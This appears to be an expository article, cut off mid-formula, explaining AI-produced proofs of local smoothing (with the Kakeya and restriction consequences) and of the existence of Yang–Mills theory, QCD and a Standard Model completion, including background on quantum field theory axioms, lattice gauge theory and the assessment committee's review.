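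杨's report, which follows OpenAI's post, describes the auxiliary equation as newly constructed. Its right-hand side is new, but the equation is a quaternionic Monge–Ampère equation, a type that had been studied before. Semyon Alesker had proved that such equations have smooth solutions on balls. OpenAI's proof required the same result for a region that is periodic in some coordinates, which the manuscript proves in an appendix. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *The Dirichlet problem for quaternionic Monge-Ampère equations on flat quaternionic quotients*, showed that the appendix's theorem is a special case of a more general one, which they obtained by what they call a simple adaptation of Zhu's 2017 doctoral thesis. Their theorem provides a second proof of this step and also covers regions that OpenAI's version excludes, such as the space between two concentric spheres in the auxiliary coordinates.

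The rest of the method also has precedents. Wang compares it to Denis Serre's compensated integrability, an inequality for positive matrices with divergence-free columns. When the matrix is the identity, Serre's inequality reduces to the isoperimetric inequality, which bounds the volume of a convex region by a constant times its surface area to the power d/(d−1), half the critical exponent.

### The simplest case of the energy estimate

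Wang's smallest model has one variable t and one remaining coordinate x between −1 and 1, with ordinary derivatives in place of quaternionic ones. The current is a 2×2 matrix A, and the auxiliary equation is φ_xx = A_tt, where φ_xx is the second derivative of φ and A_tt is the density. We can try it on

A = e^t × [[1, −x], [−x, (1 + x²)/2]].

This matrix is positive semidefinite and its columns have zero divergence. The solution is φ = −e^t(1 − x²)/2, so the integral of depth times density is (2/3)e^(2t). Its second derivative in t has three parts:

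- 2e^(2t) from the flow through the ends x = ±1;
- −(2/3)e^(2t) from a term that is never positive, whatever A is;
- (4/3)e^(2t) from the determinant of the second derivatives of φ, which can have either sign.

The third part is a problem because it can be positive or negative. The model removes it by subtracting half the integral of φ_x² from the energy. In this example, the subtracted amount is (1/3)e^(2t), and its second derivative is (4/3)e^(2t), which equals the third part. The corrected energy F is also (1/3)e^(2t), and its second derivative is 2e^(2t) − (2/3)e^(2t) = (4/3)e^(2t), the sum of the other two parts.

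If nothing flows through the ends, F'' ≤ 0, so F is concave. Suppose F is never negative for t between −3 and 3 and equals 1 at t = 1. Between t = −3 and t = 1, its graph lies on or above the line from (−3, 0) to (1, 1), so F is at least 3/4 at t = 0. So if the energy is large at a later time, it must also have been large at the start, which is the direction needed for local smoothing.

### Closing the estimate

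In the full proof, F depends on t and the two coordinates of τ. The corrected energy is between (d−1)/(d+1) and d/(d+1) of the original energy, so in three dimensions the correction removes at most half of it.

To keep the flow through the boundary small, the model first splits the wave into a fixed number of narrow cones of directions and treats each separately. The part of the boundary that the current reaches corresponds to filters aimed well outside the cone, where the wave has almost vanished. The model switches the current off before the rest of the boundary. It can do this without creating any divergence because the current flows only along surfaces on which the switch is constant. The result is

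ΔF ≤ (C/s²) · e^(−cNs) · F,

where Δ adds the second derivatives in t and the coordinates of τ, and C and c are positive constants. The right-hand side is small enough that F behaves almost like a function with ΔF ≤ 0, the analogue of concavity in three variables.

The proof then compares energies along a route through these three variables:

1. At s ≈ 1/N the filter is so broad that the model can undo it and recover the wave. The energy there is comparable to N^(−2) times the integral of |u|^p over space, where u is the wave and p is the critical exponent. A large L^p norm between times 1 and 2 therefore means a large energy.
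2. Moving out to s = 1 loses at most a factor proportional to log N. The logarithm arises because a function in the plane that depends only on s and has zero Laplacian is a constant plus a multiple of log s.
3. At s = 1 the proof moves back to time 0 and loses only a constant factor.
4. Moving in again to s ≈ 1/N at time 0 loses a second factor of log N. The energy there is at most a constant times N^(−2) times the p-th power of the starting profile's L^p norm.

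The factors N^(−2) cancel, and the two logarithms give (log N)² for the p-th power of the norm, hence (log N)^(2/p) for the norm. Going back in time directly at s ≈ 1/N would take about N short steps. If each step lost a constant factor, the total loss would be exponential in N.

So far the wave has been in a periodic space of side 100, where only finitely many frequencies lie near N. To return to ordinary space, the proof divides ordinary space into unit cubes. A wave travels a distance of at most 2 by time 2, so its values in a cube depend almost entirely on the profile in a surrounding cube of side 10. The periodic estimate applies to each of these pieces, and adding up the resulting bounds gives the bound for the whole wave. Interpolation with the known bounds at p = 2 and at fixed times covers the other values of p. Adding up the bounds for the frequency ranges then gives the full theorem,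 with the logarithms absorbed into the ε.

### What the method avoids

Wolff and his successors moved from one angular scale to the next and lost a little at each step, so their arguments typically end with a loss of N^ε. In the new proof, each radial leg of the route crosses all the intermediate scales in a single comparison. The proof also assumes no bound on how many tubes overlap, so it doesn't rely on the Kakeya conjecture, which follows from the result.

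Wang cautiously suggests that the method works because it tracks interference more precisely than an induction on scales. The energy balance is an exact identity, and the only term the proof discards has a known sign. An induction on scales uses a chain of inequalities, each of which can lose information about how waves cancel.

Unlike Gan and Wu's method, the new proof depends on flat space. It uses plane waves that solve the wave equation exactly and still make sense at complex positions, and a general curved space has no such waves. The proof therefore avoids the curved counterexamples, but it is unlikely to extend quickly to the remaining curved cases.

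### The Lean proof and the two consequences

OpenAI's Lean proof covers local smoothing. The Kakeya and restriction conjectures follow from it by previously published implications, and InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) also reports them as automatic consequences. None of the news reports mentions a separate Lean proof of either conjecture. A complete computer check of Kakeya in four dimensions would also require proving those implications in Lean, though mathematicians have relied on them for decades.

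Nobody seems to have published a statement check like the one Szeider made for ETH. Such a check should be manageable, because stating the theorem requires only Fourier transforms, L^p norms and fractional derivatives. The quaternions and the auxiliary equation appear only in the proof, which Lean's kernel checks.

The natural-language proof has had closer attention. Wang rederives the argument from its basic identities to the final theorem and reports no gap. Wang also discloses using ChatGPT and Claude to expand explanations and relate the proof to older methods. There appears to be no substantially shorter or independent proof yet, and no public account of how the model arrived at the construction. Wang does explain why quaternions suit the construction. Each coordinate and its two auxiliary partners make three real numbers, which fit naturally into a quaternion's four components.

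### A new theorem from the same proof

The first substantial follow-up came within nine days of the announcement. In *The square function estimates for cones in arbitrary dimensions and elliptic quadrics*, Temur (2026) extended the square function estimate of Guth, Hong Wang and Zhang to every higher dimension, at the critical exponent, with a loss of (log N)^(5/p).

Guth and his co-authors had used a square function estimate to prove local smoothing. Temur went the other way, from local smoothing to a square function estimate. This required bounding a wave in terms of its square function, but the local smoothing theorem can bound the square function in terms of the wave's starting data, so Temur also reused the current and the energy.

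The argument compares two currents, one formed by squaring the sum of the sectors, as OpenAI's model did, and the other by adding their separate squares. At s = 1 the filter is so narrow that only a bounded number of sectors contribute noticeably at any point, so the first current's energy is at most a constant times the second's. Temur then carries this comparison along radial legs like those above back to s ≈ 1/N, where the energies again measure the waves themselves.

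The power of the logarithm can probably be lowered. For waves in the plane it is 5/4, but Cushman, Demeter and Wu had already obtained the best possible power, 1/4. Temur also takes the relevant parts of OpenAI's 25 October manuscript as given, so the paper doesn't independently check them. The paper also yields similar estimates for functions whose frequencies lie near a sphere, an ellipsoid or certain paraboloids and hyperboloids. General smooth surfaces with the same kind of curvature would need a further argument.

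## What it means for a quantum field theory to exist

OpenAI's physics results are existence proofs for theories that physicists have used since the 1970s. QCD agrees with experiments at the largest particle colliders and explains most of the mass of ordinary matter. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the quarks in a human body have little mass of their own, and that the rest of the body's mass comes from the motion of particles and the energy of their interactions.

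Physicists calculate with QCD in two ways. At high energies the strong force is fairly weak, so they use perturbation theory, an expansion in powers of the force's strength, and keep the first few terms. At low energies the force is too strong for that, so they replace spacetime with a grid of points and calculate on a computer. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the example of the proton's mass, which perturbation theory describes poorly but grid calculations explain quantitatively from first principles.

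Neither method defines the theory. According to Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, the perturbation series diverges in most known examples. If the nth term were n!·(0.1)^n, for instance, the terms would shrink until about n = 10 and then grow without limit. The results of grid calculations change less and less as the grid gets finer, but nobody had proved that they converge. According to *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), this rarely mattered in practice, and few people worked on the problem because it seemed too difficult and not very urgent.

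### The Yang–Mills action and the path integral

A quark has three components, which physicists call colours. We choose by convention which combination of them to call "red", and gauge symmetry is the freedom to make that choice separately at every point of spacetime without changing anything physical. The gauge field A translates between the conventions at neighbouring points, so that we can compare colours there. It has one component for each of the four spacetime directions, and in QCD each component is a 3×3 matrix. The changes of convention form a group, which is SU(3) for QCD and U(1), the rotations of a circle, for electromagnetism.

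If we carry a colour around a tiny square, it may come back rotated. The field strength F measures this rotation:

F_jk = ∂_jA_k − ∂_kA_j + [A_j, A_k], where [A_j, A_k] = A_jA_k − A_kA_j.

In electromagnetism the components of A are plain numbers, so the last term is zero and F consists of the ordinary electric and magnetic fields. In Yang–Mills theory the components are matrices, which do not generally commute, so the last term remains. This term makes gluons (the particles of the strong force field) interact with each other even without quarks.

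The Yang–Mills action is a single number that measures the total field strength:

S(A) = −∫ Σ Tr(F_jk²) dx,

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrices here have squares with negative trace, so the minus sign makes S positive. To predict a quantity O, the path integral averages it over every possible field, with less weight on fields that have a larger action:

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)/4g²) dA.

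Here g is the coupling strength, and Z makes the total weight 1. When g is small, nearly all the weight lies on fields whose strength is close to zero.

These formulas use imaginary time, which lets time be treated as a fourth direction of space. Physicists call the resulting four-dimensional space Euclidean. In real time the weights would be complex numbers of absolute value 1, but in Euclidean space they are positive, so the path integral looks like an ordinary probability distribution.

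The symbol dA stands for a uniform volume over infinitely many variables, and no useful volume of this kind exists. Doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 2^n in n dimensions, so with infinitely many variables the factor is infinite. Chatterjee (2018), in *Yang-Mills for probabilists*, points out that any simple-minded definition of dA makes Z infinite. A construction has to define the average in some other way.

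### What the axioms require

In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader listed conditions under which a Euclidean theory corresponds to a quantum theory. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, which starts from a probability distribution over fields φ. A typical field is too rough to have values at points, so the axioms use φ(f), the integral of φ against a smooth function f. The axioms are conditions on G(f), the average of e^(iφ(f)).

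| Axiom | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Analyticity | G(z₁f₁ + … + z_Nf_N) is a smooth function of the complex numbers z₁ to z_N, with no singularities | Products of fields have finite averages |
| Regularity | G(f) grows no faster than a stated exponential bound | The field is not too rough |
| Euclidean invariance | Shifting, rotating or reflecting f leaves G(f) unchanged | The real-time theory obeys special relativity |
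| Reflection positivity | See below | Probabilities are never negative |
| Ergodicity | Averaging over long shifts in time gives the same result as averaging over all fields | There is only one vacuum |

Reflection positivity is the least obvious condition. It applies to any quantity A that depends only on the field at positive times. If we reflect A to negative times, take the complex conjugate and multiply by the original A, the average of the product over all fields must never be negative.

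We can test this on a field φ(t) that depends only on time. Suppose the average of φ(s)φ(t) is C(|s − t|), and let A = aφ(t₁) + bφ(t₂) with real a and b. The axiom then requires

a²C(2t₁) + 2abC(t₁ + t₂) + b²C(2t₂) ≥ 0.

If C(t) = e^(−mt), the left-hand side equals (ae^(−mt₁) + be^(−mt₂))², which is never negative. If C(t) = e^(−t²), the left-hand side can be negative. For example, with t₁ = 1/2, t₂ = 1, a = 1 and b = −6, it is 0.368 − 1.265 + 0.659 = −0.238. A random process with this correlation exists, but it does not correspond to any quantum theory.

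The reason is that the averages in the axiom become squared lengths of quantum states, from which we calculate probabilities. Osterwalder and Schrader's reconstruction of the real-time theory goes roughly like this:

1. Each quantity A at positive times represents a state. The reflected average gives the state's squared length, and we treat states of length zero as zero.
2. Shifting A later by a time t never makes the state longer. The shift therefore acts as e^(−tH), where H is an energy operator with no negative values.
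3. Replacing t by it gives e^(−itH), the usual evolution of a quantum state in real time.
4. Rotations that mix time with space become the Lorentz transformations of special relativity.
5. The constant A = 1 does not change under shifts, so it has zero energy. It represents the vacuum.

In the example, e^(−mt) becomes e^(−imt), the oscillation of a state with energy m. A correlation's decay rate in imaginary time is therefore an energy in the real-time theory.

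The resulting theory satisfies the Wightman axioms, the original mathematical definition of a quantum field theory. These require consistency with special relativity, non-negative energy, a unique vacuum, and fields that act independently at points no light signal can connect. Douglas and colleagues note that Osterwalder and Schrader had to correct their 1973 theorem. The 1975 version adds a limit on how fast averages of products of fields can grow with the number of fields.

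In a gauge theory, the gauge field depends on a choice of convention, so it cannot be a physical observable. Jaffe and Witten therefore ask for quantum fields that correspond to gauge-invariant expressions such as Tr(F_jk²).

### Why satisfying the axioms is not enough

A free field, whose particles pass through each other without interacting, satisfies all the axioms, so an existence theorem for Yang–Mills theory must also show that the theory is interacting. Douglas and colleagues proved in Lean that a free field with mass in four dimensions satisfies the axioms. According to the blog post *Formalization of QFT?*, positivity is the only one of Osterwalder and Schrader's original axioms that is not obvious for a free field.

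The distribution of a free field is Gaussian, so for every f, the average of φ(f)⁴ is three times the square of the average of φ(f)². If this fails for some f, the field is not free. For example, a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability is not Gaussian, because the average of its fourth power is 1, while three times the square of the average of its square is 3. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a project on two-dimensional φ⁴ theory, in which the energy has a term proportional to the fourth power of the field. There too, the proof that the theory is interacting is separate from the proof that it satisfies the axioms.

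In four dimensions, φ⁴ theory is interacting on any grid, but the interaction disappears as the grid spacing goes to zero, leaving a free theory. Mathematicians proved the same result for five or more dimensions in the early 1980s, and the four-dimensional case much later.

An interacting theory that satisfies the axioms might still not be Yang–Mills, so Jaffe and Witten also require its correlations at short distances to agree with the predictions of perturbation theory for Yang–Mills. Douglas and colleagues found OpenAI's first formal theorem weak on this point.

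### Wilson's lattice

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed a version of Yang–Mills theory in which everything is finite. He replaced spacetime with a lattice of points a distance ε apart, and put a matrix from the gauge group on each edge in place of the gauge field. For each small square p of the lattice, we multiply the matrices on its four edges to get U_p. The action S is the sum of Re Tr(I − U_p) over all squares, where I is the identity matrix and Re means the real part. Each configuration has weight e^(−βS), where β is proportional to 1/g².

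For U(1), each edge has an angle, and we add the angles around each square. Suppose the four angles are 10°, 20°, −5° and 15°. Their sum is 40°, so the square contributes 1 − cos 40°, or about 0.23, to the action. If we change the convention at one corner by 30°, the edge entering that corner gains 30° and the edge leaving it loses 30°. The sum is still 40°, so gauge symmetry holds exactly on the lattice. For SU(3), such a change can alter the product U_p but not its trace.

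A lattice with 32 points in each direction has about 4.2 million edges, and each edge has an SU(3) matrix described by eight numbers. The path integral is therefore an ordinary integral over about 34 million variables, each with a bounded range. Computers estimate it by random sampling. Chatterjee writes that such calculations, with quarks included, predict the masses of particles like the proton very accurately.

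Wilson's lattice also satisfies reflection positivity. Jaffe and Witten consider this a major advantage, because few methods can recover the property once an approximation has lost it. But the lattice lacks full rotational symmetry. A square grid looks the same when turned by 90° but not by 10°, so a proof has to show that full symmetry returns in the limit.

In the continuum limit the lattice spacing goes to zero, and in the infinite-volume limit the size of the lattice goes to infinity. Computer calculations for pure Yang–Mills theory put the lightest particle, a "glueball" made only of gluons, at about 1.7 GeV (a proton is about 0.94 GeV). Correlations then fade over a distance, called the correlation length, of about 0.12 femtometres (a femtometre is 10^(−15) metres). That is three steps of a lattice with a spacing of 0.04 femtometres and twelve steps if the spacing is 0.01. As the spacing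 shrinks, we also have to adjust β so that the correlation length grows without bound when measured in lattice steps. Physicists expect this to happen in four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory as β goes to infinity.

### Integrating out short distances

The standard way to control the continuum limit is renormalization, which removes the finest details a little at a time. A chain of numbers shows the basic step. Let x, y and z be neighbours with weight

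e^(−(y−x)²/2) · e^(−(z−y)²/2).

Integrating over every value of y gives a function proportional to e^(−(z−x)²/4). The middle point is gone, and its only effect is to change the coefficient in the exponent from 1/2 to 1/4.

In Yang–Mills theory, each step turns a lattice with spacing ε into one with spacing Lε, for some whole number L. With L = 2 and an initial spacing of 1/1024, ten steps give a lattice with spacing 1. Unlike in the chain, the action becomes more complicated at each step, so a proof must show that the extra terms remain under control. It must then show that the theory on the final lattice converges as the initial spacing goes to zero.

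Often mathematicians can prove only that the results stay within fixed bounds. This property, called ultraviolet stability, guarantees that the results converge along some sequence of ever finer lattices. But they might converge to a different limit along another sequence, just as the odd and even terms of 1, −1, 1, −1, … have different limits. Jaffe and Witten write that such an argument does not count as a solution unless other methods establish the properties of the limit.

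### Asymptotic freedom

Renormalization works best if the force is weak at short distances, where the process starts. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered that this is true of Yang–Mills theory. Gross now chairs the committee that is examining OpenAI's proofs. Let α(μ) be the strength of the strong force at energy μ, which corresponds to a distance proportional to 1/μ. It is proportional to g². The one-loop formula, which includes only the first quantum correction, is

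1/α(μ) = 1/α(μ₀) + (b/2π) · ln(μ/μ₀), with b = 11 − 2n/3,

where n is the number of quark types. The 11 comes from gluons. They carry colour themselves, which spreads out a quark's colour charge, so a probe that comes closer sees less of it. Each type of quark has the opposite effect and contributes −2/3. With up to 16 types b is positive, and nature has six.

At 91 GeV, the energy equivalent of the mass of the Z boson, the strong coupling is 0.118. To find it at 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) with five types of quark:

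- b = 11 − 10/3 = 7.67.
- ln(1000/91) = 2.40, so 1/α increases by 7.67 × 2.40/6.28 = 2.93.
- 1/0.118 = 8.47, and 8.47 + 2.93 = 11.40.
- α = 1/11.40, or about 0.088.

Adding the sixth type, the top quark, above its mass of 173 GeV changes the answer only to 0.089.

At lower energies, the same formula gives an α of about 0.34 at 1 GeV and infinity near 0.09 GeV. The formula assumes that α is small, so it is not reliable there. This is why physicists need the lattice to calculate the mass of a proton.

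The formula also predicts how to adjust β. In pure Yang–Mills theory with SU(3), n is 0 and b is 11, so each halving of the lattice spacing ε raises 1/α by about 1.2. Since β is proportional to 1/g², and therefore to 1/α, β should grow like log(1/ε). Chatterjee wrote in 2018 that some people doubted this and that it remained an open mathematical problem.

Asymptotic freedom helps a proof because it can keep the total error finite. If the scales are numbered from largest to smallest, α at the kth scale is roughly proportional to 1/k. If each renormalization step introduces an error of about α², the total error is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 2 however many steps there are. If α were constant, the total would grow with the number of steps.

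### Why the Standard Model needs a completion

Besides the strong force, the Standard Model has a weak force with the group SU(2) and a hypercharge force with the group U(1). Electromagnetism is a mixture of hypercharge and part of the weak force. The hypercharge field carries no hypercharge, so it doesn't weaken its own force at short distances as gluons do. The particles that carry hypercharge all screen the force, so b is negative (−41/6 at one loop) and the force gets stronger at short distances.

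The hypercharge coupling grows slowly, from about 1/98 at 91 GeV to 1/96 at 1 TeV, and the one-loop formula makes it infinite only at around 10^41 GeV. Gravity should become important at a much lower energy, about 10^19 GeV, so the problem has no effect on any experiment. But an existence proof has to cover arbitrarily short distances. If we keep the coupling finite on the lattice and let the lattice spacing go to zero, the formula predicts that the hypercharge force at ordinary distances will vanish, much as the interaction does in φ⁴ theory. The formula is unreliable for large couplings, so this argument is not a proof, but physicists generally accept its conclusion.

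OpenAI's theorem therefore covers a completion of the Standard Model, meaning a theory that agrees with it at ordinary energies but has extra ingredients at short distances to avoid this problem. One way to build a completion is to make the U(1) group part of a larger group whose elements do not commute. The field then carries charge and can weaken the force at short distances.

The Standard Model is hard to put on a lattice because the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and the most natural lattice version of a left-handed particle comes with an unwanted right-handed partner. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to remove the partner, but their method left a phase in the path integral undetermined for the full Standard Model. That problem stayed open for more than 25 years. According to Newsroom America, Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist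 at OpenAI, proposed a solution in October 2026, with the model GPT-6 Astra taking the lead on the detailed proof. His work offers a definition on the lattice, but the continuum limit still has to be considered.

### The two halves of the Clay problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of two claims about every compact simple gauge group, including SU(N) for all N ≥ 2. The first is that an interacting quantum Yang–Mills theory with that gauge group exists in four-dimensional space and satisfies axioms at least as strong as the Osterwalder–Schrader or Wightman axioms. The second is that the theory has a mass gap. OpenAI's theorem addresses the first claim.

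The vacuum has zero energy, and the theory has a mass gap if, for some Δ > 0, no state has an energy strictly between 0 and Δ. Since a particle at rest has an energy equal to its mass (in units where the speed of light is 1), every particle in a theory with a mass gap has a mass of at least Δ. A mass gap is surprising here because waves in the classical theory travel at the speed of light, and light has no gap, since a photon can have arbitrarily little energy.

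The gap matters because it limits the range of the force. With a gap Δ, correlations between points a large distance r apart fall off at least about as fast as e^(−Δr). In QCD the lightest particle is the pion, whose mass of about 0.14 GeV corresponds to a range of about 1.4 femtometres, roughly the range of the force between protons and neutrons. If some of the quarks had no mass, QCD could have massless pions and no gap, but the Clay problem concerns pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks.

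Mathematicians have long been able to prove a mass gap on a lattice when β is small, meaning the coupling is strong. Reservoir's *lgt*, a Lean project completed in May 2026, contains such a proof for the groups U(n) in two or more dimensions. But the continuum limit requires β to go to infinity, and behaviour at small β may not persist as β grows.

A property that holds at small β can fail at large β, as it does in electromagnetism. For small β, lattice theories confine charges, meaning that the energy needed to pull two opposite charges apart grows in proportion to their distance. Even U(1), the lattice version of electromagnetism, does this, although electric charges in nature separate easily. In 1980 Alan Guth showed that in four dimensions U(1) stops confining charges when β is large, and Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer later gave a fully rigorous proof. For SU(3), physicists expect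 both confinement and the mass gap to hold at every β. Computer simulations support this but do not prove it.

### Constructions before 2026

Mathematicians began with simpler theories and fewer dimensions, where fields are less rough at short distances.

| Theory | Dimensions | Main work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ⁴ | 2 | Glimm, Jaffe and others, from 1968 | Interacting theory that satisfies the axioms |
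| φ⁴ | 3 | Glimm and Jaffe; Feldman and Osterwalder, 1970s | Interacting theory that satisfies the axioms |
| U(1) with a Higgs field | 2 | Brydges, Fröhlich and Seiler, 1979–81 | Interacting gauge theory that satisfies the axioms |
| U(1) with a Higgs field | 3 | King, 1986 | Continuum limit |
| Pure U(1) | 3 and 4 | Leonard Gross, 1983; Driver, 1987 | Continuum limit, which is a free theory |
| Pure Yang–Mills | 2 | Leonard Gross, King and Sengupta; Driver, 1989 | Complete construction |

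Pure Yang–Mills theory is much easier in two dimensions, as *A Perspective on Constructive Quantum Field Theory* (2012) explains. We can choose the colour conventions so that A₁ is zero everywhere. Then [A₁, A₂] disappears and F₁₂ is ∂₁A₂, so the action is a sum of squares and the distribution is Gaussian. The result of carrying a colour around a loop still has an interesting average, because it depends on A₂ in a complicated way. In three or four dimensions, setting one component to zero leaves others that do not commute with each other.

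In March 2026, Douglas and colleagues listed the three-dimensional version as still open, along with two-dimensional Yang–Mills theory with a Higgs field. Six months later, OpenAI's model proved existence in four dimensions. Researchers had made partial progress with another method, stochastic quantization, which constructs the distribution as the long-term state of a randomly changing field.

The most extensive earlier work in four dimensions is a series of papers that Tadeusz Bałaban published in the 1980s. He started from Wilson's lattice on a torus, a finite space whose opposite sides are joined, and carried out the renormalization steps first in three dimensions and then in four. He chose the colour conventions separately in different regions and at different scales. He used asymptotic freedom to control how the coupling changes from step to step, and separately estimated the effects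 of unusually large fields, for which perturbation theory fails.

Bałaban proved ultraviolet stability, with bounds that do not depend on the lattice spacing, but he did not prove that gauge-invariant quantities, such as the average of Tr U around a large loop, converge to definite values. Without these limiting values, we cannot check the axioms or tell whether the limit is interacting. Chatterjee wrote in 2018 that nobody had constructed a continuum limit above two dimensions in which these loop averages were known to behave non-trivially.

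In 1993, Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor worked directly in continuous space. They added a quadratic term to the energy to suppress rough fields. This breaks gauge symmetry, but they showed that a suitable limit removes the term and restores the symmetry. Their construction has an infrared cutoff, which excludes effects at large distances, so it does not give a theory on all of four-dimensional space.

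Jaffe and Witten thought methods like Bałaban's could eventually produce a complete theory on a torus, but they saw no existing way to extend it to infinite space. They expected that this would first require proving a mass gap that stays above a fixed positive value as the torus grows, because distant parts of space would then have little influence on each other.

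## The existence proofs for Yang-Mills theory, QCD and a completion of the Standard Model

OpenAI's models proved that three quantum field theories exist. Pure Yang–Mills theory has only gauge fields, and QCD adds quarks. The third theory uses SU(5), a larger group that contains the groups of the strong, weak and hypercharge forces, and its left- and right-handed matter particles interact differently. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, describes pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of the other results.

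| Theory | Gauge group | Matter | Committee's position on 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills | Non-commuting, such as SU(3) | None | Passed its tests |
| QCD | SU(3) | Quarks | Not yet assessed |
| Completion of the Standard Model | SU(5) | Particles that distinguish left from right | Not yet assessed |

OpenAI had Lean proofs for Yang-Mills theory and QCD by 16 October. The material the committee released on 25 November includes several Lean and natural-language proofs, but the committee's statement does not list them by theory.

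### From a lattice to infinite space

Antipov's *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026), a news report on the committee's assessment, outlines the construction of pure Yang–Mills theory. The proof divides spacetime into a lattice of small cells, defines the fields on the lattice and shrinks the cells. Earlier attempts had stalled at the last step. The committee concluded that OpenAI's construction completes this step in four dimensions.

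The finite box containing the lattice also has to grow to fill all of space. Jaffe and Witten had expected this to require a mass gap, whose existence OpenAI's model did not prove. But a weaker kind of limit does not need one. Suppose the average of some quantity lies between −1 and 1 in every box. The averages may not converge as the box grows, but they always converge along some sequence of growing boxes. By repeatedly dropping boxes from the sequence, we can make the averages of many quantities converge together.

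The proof probably takes the infinite-volume limit this way, because Antipov reports that it does not show that the limit is unique. Another sequence of boxes might lead to a different theory.

This can happen in a magnet. Below a certain temperature, its atoms tend to point the same way as their neighbours. If we fix the atoms at the edge of a block to point up, most of those inside point up too, however large the block is, and the same holds for down. There are therefore at least two limits as the block grows to infinite size, and both are valid descriptions of a magnet.

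If the theory has a mass gap, the edge probably doesn't matter. With a lightest particle of 1.7 GeV, the edge's influence would shrink by a factor of e about every 0.12 femtometres, so at a distance of 1.2 femtometres it would be down to about e^(−10), or 0.00005. Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to behave this way and therefore to have a unique limit, but the proof doesn't show that the limit is unique.

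### What the committee tested

The physics blogger at 4gravitons had not expected an AI to settle Yang–Mills existence soon, partly because it seemed to be a social problem, in which someone would have to convince the experts that a particular construction really was Yang–Mills theory. This turned out to be the difficult part of the committee's work.

The five physicists compared the definitions in the Lean code with standard ones and checked that the formalization matched the informal proof. According to Antipov, they examined what the Lean proof depends on and tested that the code runs. Antipov dates their positive assessment to 10 November.

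Douglas and colleagues' main finding was that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was too weak to show that the theory is Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their statement of 25 November, they did not describe these tests or identify the wrong theories that the first theorem allowed.

Suppose an existence proof for Yang-Mills theory only had to produce a theory that satisfies the axioms and has a non-Gaussian observable. Eight copies of free electromagnetism, one for each gluon of SU(3), would then be enough, even though the photons in this theory do not interact. The field strength F is Gaussian in each copy, but the observable that corresponds to Tr(F²) is a sum of squares, and the square of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian. For example, if X is a standard Gaussian variable, X² − 1 has an average square of 2 and an average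 fourth power of 60, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same average square would have an average fourth power of 3 × 2² = 12.

Looking at shorter distances doesn't immediately distinguish the free theory from Yang–Mills theory, because asymptotic freedom makes gluons almost free there. In the free theory, the correlation between Tr(F²) at two points a distance r apart is proportional to 1/r⁸. With F normalized as in the action above, the Yang–Mills correlation should be roughly proportional to α²/r⁸, where α is the strength of the force at distance r.

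For SU(3) without quarks, if α is 0.118 at some distance, the one-loop formula gives 0.080 at a tenth of that distance. Moving the points ten times closer together multiplies the correlation by 100 million in the free theory, but by only about 46 million in Yang–Mills theory. A formal theorem that includes this slower growth rules out the eight photons. The Clay problem's requirement that correlations agree with perturbation theory at short distances serves the same purpose, so it would be a natural basis for the committee's tests.

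Two of the five members of the assessment committee have a long history with the problem. As 4gravitons explains, Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in the rigorous construction of such theories, and Michael Douglas has followed progress on this one for about twenty years. David Gross, the chair, made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory but is not known for this kind of mathematics. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically skilled physicists, though the blogger knows of no direct connection between them and the problem. Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee could concentrate on the statement, where this kind of experience helps most.

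The physicists understand the proof itself much less well. The manuscript is reportedly 1,147 pages long. Antipov reports that they used OpenAI's own model Astra to study the code and acknowledged that their understanding was still incomplete. This gap makes it harder to tell which ideas are new and whether they would work for other theories, though it does not affect whether the theorem is true.

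It also makes credit harder to assign. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission does not properly credit the earlier work its construction rests on, but they do not name that work in the statement. Bałaban's papers from the 1980s are the obvious candidate, since he also started from a lattice and controlled the theory as the spacing shrank. This is only a guess, and the proof could draw as much on other work.

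### Half of the Clay problem

The Clay problem has two parts, existence and the mass gap, and the mass gap is still open. Antipov wrote on 1 December that OpenAI's model had not proved the mass gap and that nobody had won the million-dollar prize.

The existence of a theory does not imply that it has a mass gap. Free electromagnetism in four dimensions, for example, exists as a rigorous theory and has no gap. A proof of the gap for Yang–Mills theory has to use the way gluons interact at large distances, where the force is strong. Asymptotic freedom helps with short distances, so it is not obvious that the methods behind the existence proof will help much in proving the gap.

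The Clay problem covers every compact simple gauge group and sets a minimum standard for the axioms. Antipov reports that the committee considers the existence half of the problem solved, but he doesn't list the groups or the axioms in the formal theorem. Someone deciding whether the result meets the Clay conditions would need to check both.

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, have also used language models to work on Yang–Mills theory, and posted their unfinished work. According to 4gravitons, OpenAI's timeline puts its own result first. Douglas and colleagues have received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and plan to review them as time permits.

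### What quarks add

QCD requires averaging over quark fields as well as gauge fields. Quark fields anticommute, meaning that ψ₁ψ₂ = −ψ₂ψ₁, so the square of any component is zero and the fields cannot be ordinary random variables. But for a fixed gauge field, we can compute the integral over the quark fields exactly. For each type of quark, with mass m, it equals the determinant of D + m, where D is the Dirac operator, which describes how a quark moves through the gauge field.

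The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. For QCD, the non-zero eigenvalues of D come in pairs iλ and −iλ, so each pair contributes

(m + iλ)(m − iλ) = m² + λ²,

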